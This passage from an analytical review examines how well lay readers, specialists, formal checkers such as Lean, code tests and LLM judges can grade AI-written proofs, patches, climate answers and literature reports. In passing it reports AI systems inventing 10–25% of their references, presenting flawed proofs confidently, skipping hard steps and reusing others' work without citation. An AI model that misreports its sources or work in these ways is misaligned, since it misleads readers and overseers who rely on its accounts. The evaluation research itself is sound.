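Lay readers can predict some replications because their lifelong experience of other people helps them judge whether a claim about everyday behaviour is plausible. Surprising findings about people fail to replicate more often. Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou mention a study in which participants became less religious after looking at a picture of Rodin's *The Thinker*. The study did not replicate, and the researchers who ran it have since called it silly.

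Strength of evidence also helps predict whether a finding will replicate. In the data that Gordon and colleagues pooled, about 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. These rates imply that trusting only the stronger results would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the researchers' markets. Lay readers can use this cue without understanding the study if someone describes the evidence in words, so some of their improvement from 59% to 67% may come from following labels such as "moderate evidence".

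Hoogeveen and colleagues picked out the main claim for their lay readers, decided which details mattered and stated the strength of the evidence. *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022) tested lay readers without that help, showing them raw material from the published papers. Their answers had only limited power to predict whether the studies replicated. This was a separate experiment, so the wording may not explain the whole difference, but the result supports the argument that translation into plain language is what makes lay judgement informative.

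### Where these results stop applying

People can explain almost any result once they have heard it, so plausibility is a less reliable guide to replication than it seems. WSJ Free Expression's *Social Science Has a Replication Problem* gives an example from Samuel Stouffer's research on soldiers in the Second World War. Stouffer found that men from cities coped better with army life than men from the countryside, which sounds obvious because they were used to crowds and strangers. The opposite result would have sounded equally obvious, because men from the countryside had known harder conditions. Hoogeveen's participants also read each result before judging it, which may partly explain why they said yes so often.

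Outside social science, even experts have predicted replications badly. Marcoci and colleagues describe a survey on five mouse studies in cancer biology, none of which replicated. The forecasters had written an average of about 90 papers each, but they correctly predicted whether a replication would find a significant effect in the same direction only 30% of the time. Five studies are too few to say much about expertise in general, but everyday experience is unlikely to help lay readers predict the results of studies on tumours in mice. Even within social science, the evidence suggests that success depends on the type of question, as researchers did no better than chance when they forecast 22 tests of whether established social theories held in a new setting.

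Replication is also an imperfect measure of truth. The two projects behind the lay study defined success differently. The Social Sciences Replication Project required a p-value below 0.05, while Many Labs 2 required one below 0.0001 because its samples were much larger. SCORE's replication team retested 274 claims and found a significant result in the original direction for 55% (Tyner et al., 2026, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*). Across the thirteen measures of success the team applied, the rate ranged from 29% to 75%.

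A forecast may be right by one measure of replication success and wrong by another. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the SCORE data and concluded that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to determine definitively whether a finding replicated. A finding can also replicate even if its explanation is wrong, and neither the forecasts nor the replications test the explanation.

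### Lay judgement of AI-written claims

Lay readers could probably give the same kind of warning about an AI-written report on human behaviour. Someone who has checked the report would have to state its main claim and the strength of its evidence in plain words. If most readers then found the claim hard to believe, an expert would have good reason to look at it first.

Without that check, lay readers would face a different problem from the one Hoogeveen's participants solved. Those participants could trust the descriptions because researchers had run each study and obtained the result. An AI-written report may describe a study that nobody ran or, like the sleep report, misstate what a real one found. If it also overstates the strength of the evidence, a reader who sensibly relies on the stated strength will overestimate it too.

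The writing is also a weaker clue to whether a study will replicate when a language model produced it. In *The Language of Non Replicable Research* (2024), Herzenstein and colleagues found that human-written papers that failed to replicate tended to be vaguer and to use more persuasive language, such as positive words. They suggest that researchers with weaker results may try harder to persuade. A language model can write specific, measured prose about a weak result as easily as about a strong one.

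Plausibility could mislead readers in the same way, since a model trained on human writing can easily produce a false claim that fits common sense. By the estimate above, lay readers accepted 83% of the findings that replicated and 67% of those that did not. If the false claims had been as plausible as the true ones, readers would have accepted 83% of both, and their accuracy would have dropped to about 51%.

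A language model could also write the plain-language descriptions to save experts' time. An expert would still have to compare each description with the original, because a lay reader cannot tell whether it has dropped a qualification or changed the claim. For a long report, that comparison might take nearly as long as grading the report directly.

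## Proofs and code, where a mechanical check can replace a grader

A computer can sometimes check a mathematical proof step by step or test a program on inputs with known outputs. Someone who knows little about the subject can then get a verdict that doesn't depend on their judgement, as long as an expert has specified the right thing to check.

### How Lean checks a proof

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks mathematical arguments written in a formal language. OpenAI and many mathematicians use one named Lean. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first writes the statement in Lean's language, where a number is even if it equals some whole number added to itself. Given a = r + r and b = s + s, the proof has to supply a number that gives a + b when added to itself, and r + s is that number. Lean then checks that (r + r) + (s + s) equals (r + s) + (r + s), using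 rules of addition derived from its definitions and basic rules of logic. A small core program, the kernel, checks the finished proof the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

A persuasive phrase such as "by a standard argument" has no effect on the kernel. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, but Lean then gives a warning. When OpenAI released Lean proofs for ten old problems in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that they contained no "sorry". A non-expert can run Lean, look for the warning and have Lean list any extra assumptions. This takes some skill with computers but no understanding of the proof.

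### What a valid proof leaves open

Lean checks the formal statement, which may not be the theorem that the author had in mind. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number n greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In logical notation, there must be numbers p and q such that

$$p \text{ is prime} \;\wedge\; q \text{ is prime} \;\wedge\; p + q = n$$

where ∧ means "and". Now suppose the author types an arrow, meaning "if … then", in place of the second "and":

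$$(p \text{ is prime} \;\wedge\; q \text{ is prime}) \;\rightarrow\; p + q = n$$

This version is trivial to prove. Setting p = 4 and q = 4 makes the "if" part false, because 4 is not prime, so the whole statement is logically true for every n. Lean would accept the proof, and a non-expert who saw it pass might announce that an AI system had proved Goldbach's conjecture.

Definitions can cause the same trouble. For natural numbers, Lean computes 3 − 5 as 0, so a familiar-looking formula may not mean what a reader expects. A careful amateur could find the wrong arrow in the Goldbach example, but a research theorem may depend on hundreds of definitions that only specialists know.

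The formal proof can also differ from the written one. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If the proofs are different, the Lean check is evidence for the result but not for the paper's argument.

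A valid proof of the right statement may still be old or unimportant. Lean would accept the proof about even numbers, which is both. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Checking the solutions in Lean could not have revealed this, because Lean doesn't compare proofs with the literature.

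### Expert grading of proofs in ordinary language

Most AI-written proofs are still in ordinary mathematical prose, so people have to grade them. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven AI models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school competition that requires full proofs. Each of the four judges had been on their country's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad or had reached the last stage of selection. Two judges independently marked each solution out of 7, following a scheme they had prepared from verified solutions.

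The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven models scored below 5%. Almost all the solutions were presented as complete proofs, so graders could not use a model's confidence to tell correct proofs from incorrect ones. These scores are now out of date, since by July 2025 an OpenAI model had scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Petrov and colleagues gave three LLM judges the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of grading. The table compares the total scores, out of 42, that graders gave four of the models.

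| Model that wrote the proofs | Human judges | Claude 3.7 as judge | o3-mini as judge | o4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

The LLM judges were too generous, and unevenly enough to distort the ranking. o3-mini ranked QwQ first of the eleven models, while the human judges ranked it near the bottom. The human scores are also flawed, because the judges graded the four best models in a later round without full anonymity. But knowing a model's name is unlikely to explain a gap of six points or more between those four and the rest.

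Newer LLM judges may be much better. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test on research-level theoretical computer science, ran GPT-5.5 three times on each proof and accepted the proof if at least two runs judged it correct. All ten accepted proofs were correct. However, a judge whose acceptances are wrong a quarter of the time would still have a 6% chance of getting all ten right, and the result doesn't show how many correct proofs were rejected.

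Research problems need more specialised graders than competition problems. For the first batch of *First Proof* (2026), mathematicians chose ten questions from their own research and published the answers only in encrypted form, so that no model could have seen them. In the organisers' own trials, public models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two survived expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI also tried the problems with an internal model. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company first thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. OpenAI employs strong mathematicians, but in the terms used here they were presumably near-experts on that problem.

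The organisers graded the second batch formally. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report recruiting 30 specialists, three for each problem, from lists that the problems' authors suggested. Two or three specialists refereed each of 39 solutions from four AI systems without knowing which system had written it. They rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit only for rejection. An error counted as minor only if the referee was sure that another specialist could fix it without anyone having to review the correction.

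The editors passed 17 of the 39 solutions, meaning that these needed minor revisions at most. The 17 covered seven of the ten problems. Referees repeatedly found that the AI systems proved routine steps in great detail and skipped over the hardest ones. This can mislead a non-expert, who can follow the routine steps and may reasonably take them as a sign of care.

One rejected solution, to a problem about an equation with random noise, cited a theorem as if it held everywhere. The theorem holds only "almost everywhere", and the argument depended on the difference. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. Another solution cited a proposition that was essentially the result to be proved, but the cited paper contains no such proposition. A patient near-expert might have caught this error by checking the paper.

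Judging whether solutions credited their sources also required specialists. Several correct solutions to a problem about Möbius bands followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz without proper acknowledgement, and one reused his terminology and labels without citing the paper. A reader who didn't know the paper would probably have credited the AI system with his ideas.

For the third batch, in October 2026, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, answered nine of the ten problems correctly, and GPT-6 Astra, the model it was mainly built on, answered seven. But only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's had negative average scores for exposition.

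### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Thirty specialists can referee a few dozen solutions in two days, but OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026. An unreleased model produced them after working on about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI grouped them into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

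OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. Accounts differ on whether outside experts or OpenAI's own audit found the error.

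These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, which is a poor estimate of the error rate because nobody had read most of the others closely. The results with Lean proofs can't be used to get a better estimate, because they may be the easier ones to formalise, and because a faulty proof would tend to fail formalisation and stay in the unchecked group. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some errors, possibly serious, in the unformalised proofs. He wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

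Mathematicians who looked at the papers mostly commented on things that Lean doesn't check. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 in his area, number theory. He considered only seven relevant and found only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

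A Lean proof can make experts confident in a theorem before they can learn anything from the proof. One of the most important manuscripts in the release claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate solutions to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) was "pretty sure" the manuscript was right because it has a Lean proof. But he said humans seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs in the release so far. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper unclear and full of references to earlier work, with no explanation of why that work applied.

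### Tests for code

Programmers check code by running tests, each of which gives the program an input and compares the result with the expected one. Anyone can run the tests and read the results, but passing them is weaker evidence than a Lean proof because tests cover only some inputs. Suppose a function is meant to return the median of a list, and the tests use the lists [1, 2, 3] and [4, 6, 9]. If it returns the middle item instead, it passes both tests, but for [9, 1, 2] it returns 1 when the median is 2. A test can also be too strict, for example if it requires an exact error message that wasn't in the instructions.

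SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the most prominent coding benchmark, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI system writes a *patch*, a change to the code, which is graded by running tests from the project. Human reviewers had already screened the problems for unfair tests, but in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 because, as with Humanity's Last Exam, picking problems that models fail raises the share of faulty ones. In a separate post on coding evaluations, OpenAI explains that programmers write such tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions.

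Passing tests also doesn't guarantee that a project's maintainers, who decide which changes enter it, would accept the code. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers to review 296 patches that five AI models had written for three of the benchmark's twelve projects. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch.

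The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided the models' approval rates by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests, compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches only had poor style, but others broke other code or failed to fix the original problem.

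The baseline is uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches. The true approval rate could plausibly lie between about 55% and 81%, and METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. The models also had no chance to revise their patches after feedback, as human programmers normally do, so part of the gap may reflect the one-shot format rather than the models' ability.

METR also checked for the problem OpenAI's audit had found, which was that tests sometimes reject valid patches. Among 27 issues where a patch had failed the tests, maintainers found only one such case. This result is easier to reconcile with the audit's if the maintainers applied a higher standard. A test that rejects a correct but clumsily written patch is flawed, but a maintainer might reject that patch too.

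### The expertise that remains

Lean removes the need for an expert to check each step of a proof, which is usually the slowest part of refereeing. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and the Lean version has about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that two weeks later five physicists said they were satisfied, after checking that the Lean version matched the problem, although they said of the written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

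That check still required people with deep expertise, and OpenAI had convened the committee itself. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians had advised AI companies not to choose in advance who sees their results first, partly because the choice may be biased. Publishing the formal statement and its definitions would let any specialist check them. Specialists would also have to decide whether the result is new and how much it matters.

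Tests remove less of the expert's work. A non-expert can confirm that code passes, but a programmer who knows what the code is for has to decide whether the tests are fair and cover enough cases. A maintainer then has to judge whether the code is acceptable for the project, and METR's 68% baseline shows that even maintainers don't judge this very consistently.

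## Climate answers graded by educators, early-career researchers and senior scientists

No program can check an account of how stable the Atlantic's currents are the way Lean can check a proof. Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026) call such questions "verification-poor" in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*. Nobody can rerun the climate as an experiment, so the best available answer is whatever specialists conclude after weighing the evidence. Evaluators can therefore only compare raters' grades with those of people who know more.

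*CLINB* (Climate Intelligence Benchmark), from Google DeepMind and academic co-authors, compared grading by three groups of raters (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025). It uses nearly 200 questions that people had typed into a climate chatbot. Some have well-established answers, but researchers still debate 29% of the questions.

### Three groups and three phases

The 17 "Advocates" run public workshops that explain reports by the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research. Nine have a PhD and ten have written or co-written a scientific paper, so they are not lay raters. The 40 "Experts" are academics, mostly doctoral students and postdocs. Five of the six "Scientists" are climate scientists with senior roles in IPCC and US national reports, and the sixth is a specialist in climate finance. Most Experts were probably near-experts on any given question, since a doctoral student who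 works on hurricanes rarely also does research on carbon prices.

In the first phase, Experts and Advocates produced answers of up to 500 words with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter Google model. The model drafted an outline and then a full answer, and the person edited both. Experts curated 92% of these "hybrid" answers and Advocates 8%. Each question also received an answer from the model alone and a "merged" answer, in which the model combined the others.

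In the second phase, raters compared pairs of answers, picked the better one and marked at least one quality on which it was superior. Nobody graded their own answers. The raters gave 8,654 preferences, 70% from Experts and 30% from Advocates, but this was only about two per pair, and their votes often conflicted. On a question about a large set of simulations run with the climate model CESM1, the answer with the most votes named the wrong atmospheric component. Some raters had pointed out this mistake, but counting votes alone would have hidden their objection.

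In the third phase, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each question from the answers and votes, and the six Scientists corrected it, which let their knowledge inform a much larger number of grades. In *The AI-Augmented Scientist*, published in The Climate Brink, CLINB co-author Zeke Hausfather gives an example from writing a climate rubric. When asked what would happen to temperatures if CO2 emissions stopped, AI systems often claimed that much more warming was already on the way, but more recent research puts the further warming near zero. A rater who had learned the older view would probably have marked those answers correct.

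### Whether the Advocates were weaker graders

Huebscher and colleagues conclude that the Advocates were worse than the Experts at telling good answers from bad ones. They base this on the Advocates' Elo scores for the four kinds of answer, which were close together.

| Kind of answer | Score from Experts | Score from Advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, curated by Advocates | 1048 ± 24 | 1050 ± 38 |
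| Model alone | 1023 ± 16 | 1066 ± 29 |
| Hybrid, curated by Experts | 1013 ± 13 | 984 ± 20 |
| Merged | 997 ± 19 | 1062 ± 26 |

The Advocates' scores span 82 points, compared with 51 for the Experts' scores. Advocates preferred the model's unaided answer to an Expert-curated one about 62% of the time, while Experts were almost evenly split, at 51%. The Advocates rated three kinds of answer within 16 points of each other, and all three clearly above the Experts' answers.

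The Advocates' margins of error are wider than the Experts', but the Advocates cast only 30% of the votes. That difference alone should make their margins about 1.5 times as wide, even if both groups voted equally consistently. The actual ratios are between 1.4 and 1.8, so there is little evidence that the Advocates voted more erratically.

The spread of scores is a poor measure of grading skill, because raters who always vote for the longer answer will produce widely spaced scores, while excellent raters will produce close scores if the answers are about equally good. The Advocates may still have been weaker graders, as GPQA's results for educated outsiders would suggest. They rated merged answers highly, while the Experts rated those answers lowest. The Advocates may have rewarded broad coverage without noticing confused claims, or the Experts may have undervalued coverage.

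### Producing an answer and grading one

The Advocates produced better answers than the Experts. Even the Experts rated the Advocates' answers 35 points above their own group's, which corresponds to winning 55% of votes. In a later experiment rated only by Experts, Advocates had curated the hybrid answer in 8% of the comparisons that included one, but in 13% of those that a hybrid won. An Advocate's hybrid answer therefore won about 1.7 times as often as an Expert's.

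These results don't show that the Advocates improved on the model. The Experts scored the Advocates' answers 25 points above the model's unaided answers, which is within the margins of error. Hybrid answers ranked first on 70.3% of the questions, but the average question had nearly five hybrid answers and two from the model, so ranking the answers at random would have put a hybrid first about 70% of the time.

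Records from the editing tool show that the Advocates annotated their drafts more, searched more for evidence and added more of it. Someone writing an answer can leave out whatever they can't confirm, but a grader has to deal with every claim in both answers, including claims they would never have made. To choose the better answer about stopping emissions, for example, a rater has to know or discover that the older view is out of date. Huebscher and colleagues also suspect that their tool helped less with comparing answers than with writing them. This could explain why the Advocates wrote good answers but graded poorly, if they did grade poorly. But the Advocates had also passed an interview and seem to have worked harder, so the comparison mixes knowledge with effort, like the earlier ones between crowdworkers and freelancers.

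Senior scientists also change a text more when they have time to work on it. In Buck and colleagues' study, 13 climate scientists spent about 46 hours turning AI drafts on the Atlantic's currents into a report of nearly 8,000 words. They kept most of the AI-written material but contributed 58.3% of the final content, and the reference list grew from 26 to 67. CLINB's human editors usually cut references. Hybrid answers averaged 4.8 and the model's own averaged 9.2, though a 500-word answer has less room for sources. The 13 scientists were co-authors of the study, but the result suggests that specialists can find many gaps in an AI draft that they might miss when quickly comparing two answers.

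### The disagreement over GPT-5

Huebscher and colleagues then had six AI models answer the questions without web search, and compared their answers with each other and with the best hybrid answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the comparisons using the rubrics and a report on which links worked. Experts graded 1,976 comparisons among five of the systems, with three raters for each, and the Scientists graded 72.

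| System | LLM judge | Experts | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1150 ± 19 | 906 ± 18 | 1040 ± 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1135 ± 19 | 1115 ± 20 | 1149 ± 111 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1018 ± 18 | 950 ± 20 | 959 ± 114 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 969 ± 18 | 1015 ± 18 | 943 ± 144 |
| Hybrid | 945 ± 18 | 1015 ± 20 | 910 ± 115 |

GPT-5 came first with the LLM judge (1150) and last with the Experts (906). Part of this gap arises because the judge also graded two weaker models, which raised the scores of the other five. If the judge's scores are shifted so that these five average 1000, as they do for both human groups, GPT-5 gets 1107, still about 200 points above its score from the Experts. The Scientists' ranking differs from the judge's only in putting Claude ahead of GPT-5 (Kendall's tau = 0.8). Tau between the Scientists' and Experts' rankings is −0.1.

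Huebscher and colleagues attribute the Experts' votes partly to *familiarity bias*, a preference for a style that raters have seen often. The Experts had spent two phases reading and editing Gemini's writing, while GPT-5 wrote more tersely and used more mathematical notation. GPT-5 also provided no images. Huebscher and colleagues say the Experts penalised this, while the Scientists considered images secondary.

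Images clearly affected the Experts' votes. The Experts scored the hybrid answers lowest of the five on knowledge, at 831, but the hybrids tied for second overall, helped by an image score of 1486. GPT-5's image score was 633. The Experts also gave GPT-5 only 975 for knowledge, where the judge ranked it first. Missing images don't explain that knowledge score unless a poor first impression affected the other grades.

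Familiarity is a less convincing explanation, because Claude's style should also have been unfamiliar, yet the Experts ranked Claude first overall and above Gemini 2.5 Pro on presentation. They may have disliked GPT-5's terse style for reasons unrelated to Gemini. If new readers would find that style just as hard to follow, the low grade is partly a fair judgement of clarity. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests that complex language can make raters more likely to believe a text, but here complex language seems to have had the opposite effect.

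There is some evidence that raters' earlier work can affect their later ratings. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) found that raters who had previously seen AI-written critiques reported more problems than raters who hadn't, even when both groups worked without critiques. This is evidence of a lasting habit rather than a preference for a familiar style. A direct test of familiarity bias would have new raters judge the same comparisons, using people with similar training who hadn't worked on CLINB's first two phases.

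The instructions may also have contributed to the disagreement. The judge was instructed to disregard style unless the presentation had serious flaws, whereas the Experts' form let them give presentation or images as reasons for a preference. LLM judges can be very sensitive to such instructions. When Huebscher and colleagues only asked the same judge to choose the better answer, o3's score rose from 1019 to 1504 and the hybrids' fell from 945 to 567.

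### What the Scientists' 72 comparisons can settle

The evidence is thin for Huebscher and colleagues' claim that the Scientists agreed with the LLM judge. The Scientists' 72 comparisons were spread among five systems, so each system appeared about 29 times, which is why the margins of error exceed 100 points. The hybrid answers scored 130 points below GPT-5, but even that gap is too small to establish that GPT-5 is better.

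The 72 comparisons also came from cases where the Experts and the judge had disagreed. Such cases efficiently show which of the two is closer to the Scientists, but they can't show how close either one is. Suppose the Experts and the judge agree on 700 of 1,000 comparisons, and the Scientists would reject the shared verdict in 200 of those. If the Scientists side with the judge in 60% of the other 300, the judge does better than the Experts but is still wrong 320 times by the Scientists' standard. A sample of disagreements would miss 200 of those errors, because the Experts made them too.

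All six Scientists are co-authors and had edited the rubrics the judge used, which could explain some of their agreement with it. This is less of a concern because, in another of the paper's experiments, the judge's scores hardly changed when it used the rubrics without the Scientists' edits, and GPT-5 still came first when the judge had no question-specific rubrics.

The paper describes in detail only one disagreement between the Scientists and the judge, over a question about which data and measurement tools are best for modelling and disclosing climate risk. The Scientists preferred an AI model's answer to a hybrid one, citing its style and clarity. The judge preferred the hybrid because it discussed uncertainty more fully, and scored it 9.5 out of 10 on that part of the rubric, against 5.0 for the model's answer. Huebscher and colleagues say they don't mean to second-guess the human verdict,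 but they present the judge's choice as a way to reduce presentation bias. They may be right about this case. But if senior scientists can be swayed by presentation, their agreement with the judge about GPT-5 is weaker evidence that the Experts were wrong.

### References that raters do not open

Huebscher and colleagues report that the models invented 10% to 25% of their references. If the invented references were spread at random, an answer with seven references, like the model's answer about climate risk, would have about a 52% chance of containing at least one at the lower rate and an 87% chance at the higher rate. A rater who checked two of the seven would find an invented one about 19% to 44% of the time.

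The LLM judge's results suggest that a rater who opens no links could score the answers very differently. About a quarter of o3's links were invented. When Huebscher and colleagues stopped the judge from penalising invalid links, o3's score rose from 1019 to 1321, and the hybrids' fell from 945 to 749.

The Experts seem to have noticed o3's poor sourcing, because they gave it the lowest citation score of the five systems, 808. But they also gave it the highest knowledge score, 1078. Both scores can be reasonable, since a true claim may have a bad link, but raters then have to check the claim some other way. Huebscher and colleagues suspect that fully checking the technical details would have taken the Experts too long. Images are much easier to judge, and the Experts' image scores spanned 853 points, compared with 247 for knowledge.

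Bulian and colleagues asked people with relevant education to rate short climate answers, and advised them against extensive research. The accuracy ratings for GPT-4's answers were almost unrelated to how well Wikipedia supported those answers, with a correlation of 0.03. Some accurate answers may have lacked support because Wikipedia didn't cover the point. But raters also missed real problems. In a separate test of 30 answers that each contained a known problem, a majority of three unaided raters caught only 60%.

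An automatic link check can catch some invented references, but it also makes mistakes. In the climate risk example, it flagged one of the hybrid answer's links as invalid even though a person had curated the references, so some flagged links are probably broken or blocked rather than invented. A working link shows only that a page exists. Up to half of the sources were inaccessible, some because of paywalls, so the judge could not confirm that they supported the claims. AI systems that search the web while writing probably invent fewer references than these 2025 models did from memory, but a rater still has to read the source to check whether it supports the claim.

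## Literature reports graded by near-experts and deep experts

In 2023, when researchers mostly asked crowdworkers to judge long AI-written answers, Xu and colleagues hired specialists in seven fields, one to three per field, to choose the better of two answers to questions from Reddit. Each choice took 15 to 30 minutes. Two specialists picked the same answer about 80% of the time, compared with 73% for the crowdworkers who judged WebGPT's answers, though the two groups saw different questions. In the fields with more than one specialist, kappa ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the specialists' choices 68% of the time.

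Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) ran a larger version with GPT-4 and 698 questions, and asked specialists to mark the errors in each answer. The specialists preferred GPT-4's answer to the most popular human one 80.7% of the time, but they agreed only weakly with each other (average alpha 0.36). In physics, alpha was 0.01, although that figure comes from only about 14 questions.

Most of these specialists were probably near-experts, since a degree in economics covers little of the research on any one question. They valued different things in an answer, and they may also have disagreed because they lacked knowledge that deep experts would have.

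### The same raters at two depths of knowledge

Hwang and colleagues, at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tested the effect of deeper knowledge by having the same people grade as near-experts and as deep experts. They studied ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions from real users. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each report four scores and averages them:

- *Coverage*: the share of the points in a rubric that the report includes.
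- *Relevance*: the share of its paragraphs that address the question.
- *Citation precision*: the share of its citations that at least partly support the claims attached to them.
- *Citation recall*: the share of its claims that the citations fully support.

In the first round, the five raters received random questions. For each question, they read reports from three of six systems and ranked them, with ties allowed. Each set of reports took 45 to 50 minutes and was ranked by two raters. Four of the five raters then picked familiar questions for the near-expert round, and all five wrote their own questions for the deep-expert round. In these two rounds, they also graded the reports on the qualities that the judge scores, and each set took about 90 minutes.

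In the first round, two raters gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs, where a pair counts as a disagreement if only one rater called it a tie. Hwang and colleagues say that agreement rises to 82.9% if those one-sided ties get half credit, but half credit could raise it to 77.5% at most. A figure of 82.9% would fit giving them full credit or leaving them out. Either way, the raters picked opposite winners in only 11% to 17% of pairs.

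Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. When Hwang and colleagues compared only a strong system and a weak one, the raters agreed on 73.1% of pairs and the judge agreed with the raters on 83.7%. For the two best systems, the figures were 55.3% and 43.4%. An evaluator can therefore report much higher agreement just by including an obviously weak system.

### Ranking systems and ranking single reports

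The judge agreed more closely with the raters on the ranking of the six systems (Kendall's tau = 0.40) than on individual reports (tau = 0.25).

Averaging can produce this difference. Suppose one system is slightly better than another, and a judge prefers the better system's report in 60% of comparisons. The judge is wrong 40% of the time, but over 100 comparisons it has about a 97% chance of favouring the better system overall.

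Averaging doesn't help when a judge consistently favours the wrong system. The raters placed Elicit, a commercial research assistant, fifth of the six systems, and the judge placed it second. Without Elicit, the system-level tau rose to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues suspect that converting all reports to a common format, which changed how Elicit's looked, may have caused part of the disagreement. Dropping a system after seeing the results is a generous way to calculate agreement, and with only five systems left, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes tau by 0.2.

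Agreement on individual reports isn't always so low. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), three experts scored 72 reports from six systems, and the automatic scores correlated with the experts' average ratings at a tau of about 0.70 to 0.75. Averaging three experts' ratings removes some of the noise in a single expert's rating, and the systems may also have differed more in quality.

In Ai2's first round, the judge matched a rater's preference on 51.6% of pairs, nearly as often as a second rater did. This doesn't necessarily mean that such a judge is about as good as a person. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) seems to provide even stronger evidence in the judge's favor. Its judge agreed with 68% of experts' individual votes on ten pairs of AI-written research reports, while the experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time.

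Those numbers are about what we would expect if the judge always picked the better report and each expert independently did so 70% of the time. Two such experts would agree with each other in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, and the judge would agree with each expert in 70%. But the numbers would be the same if the judge always picked the more polished report and each expert independently did so 70% of the time.

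### What deeper knowledge changed

The table shows how often the judge and the raters gave the same verdict on a pair of reports in Ai2's near-expert and deep-expert rounds.

| What the judge's score was compared with | Near-experts (60 pairs) | Deep experts (75 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Average of the rater's own grades | 66.7% | 58.7% |
| Rater's grade for coverage | 58.3% | 60.0% |
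| Rater's grade for relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Rater's grade for citation precision | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Rater's grade for citation recall | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge grades more like a near-expert than a deep expert. On overall preference, it matched the near-experts on 39 of 60 pairs and the deep experts on 43 of 75, a difference of 7.7 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically varies by chance, would be

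$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{60} + \frac{0.573 \times 0.427}{75}} \approx 0.084$$

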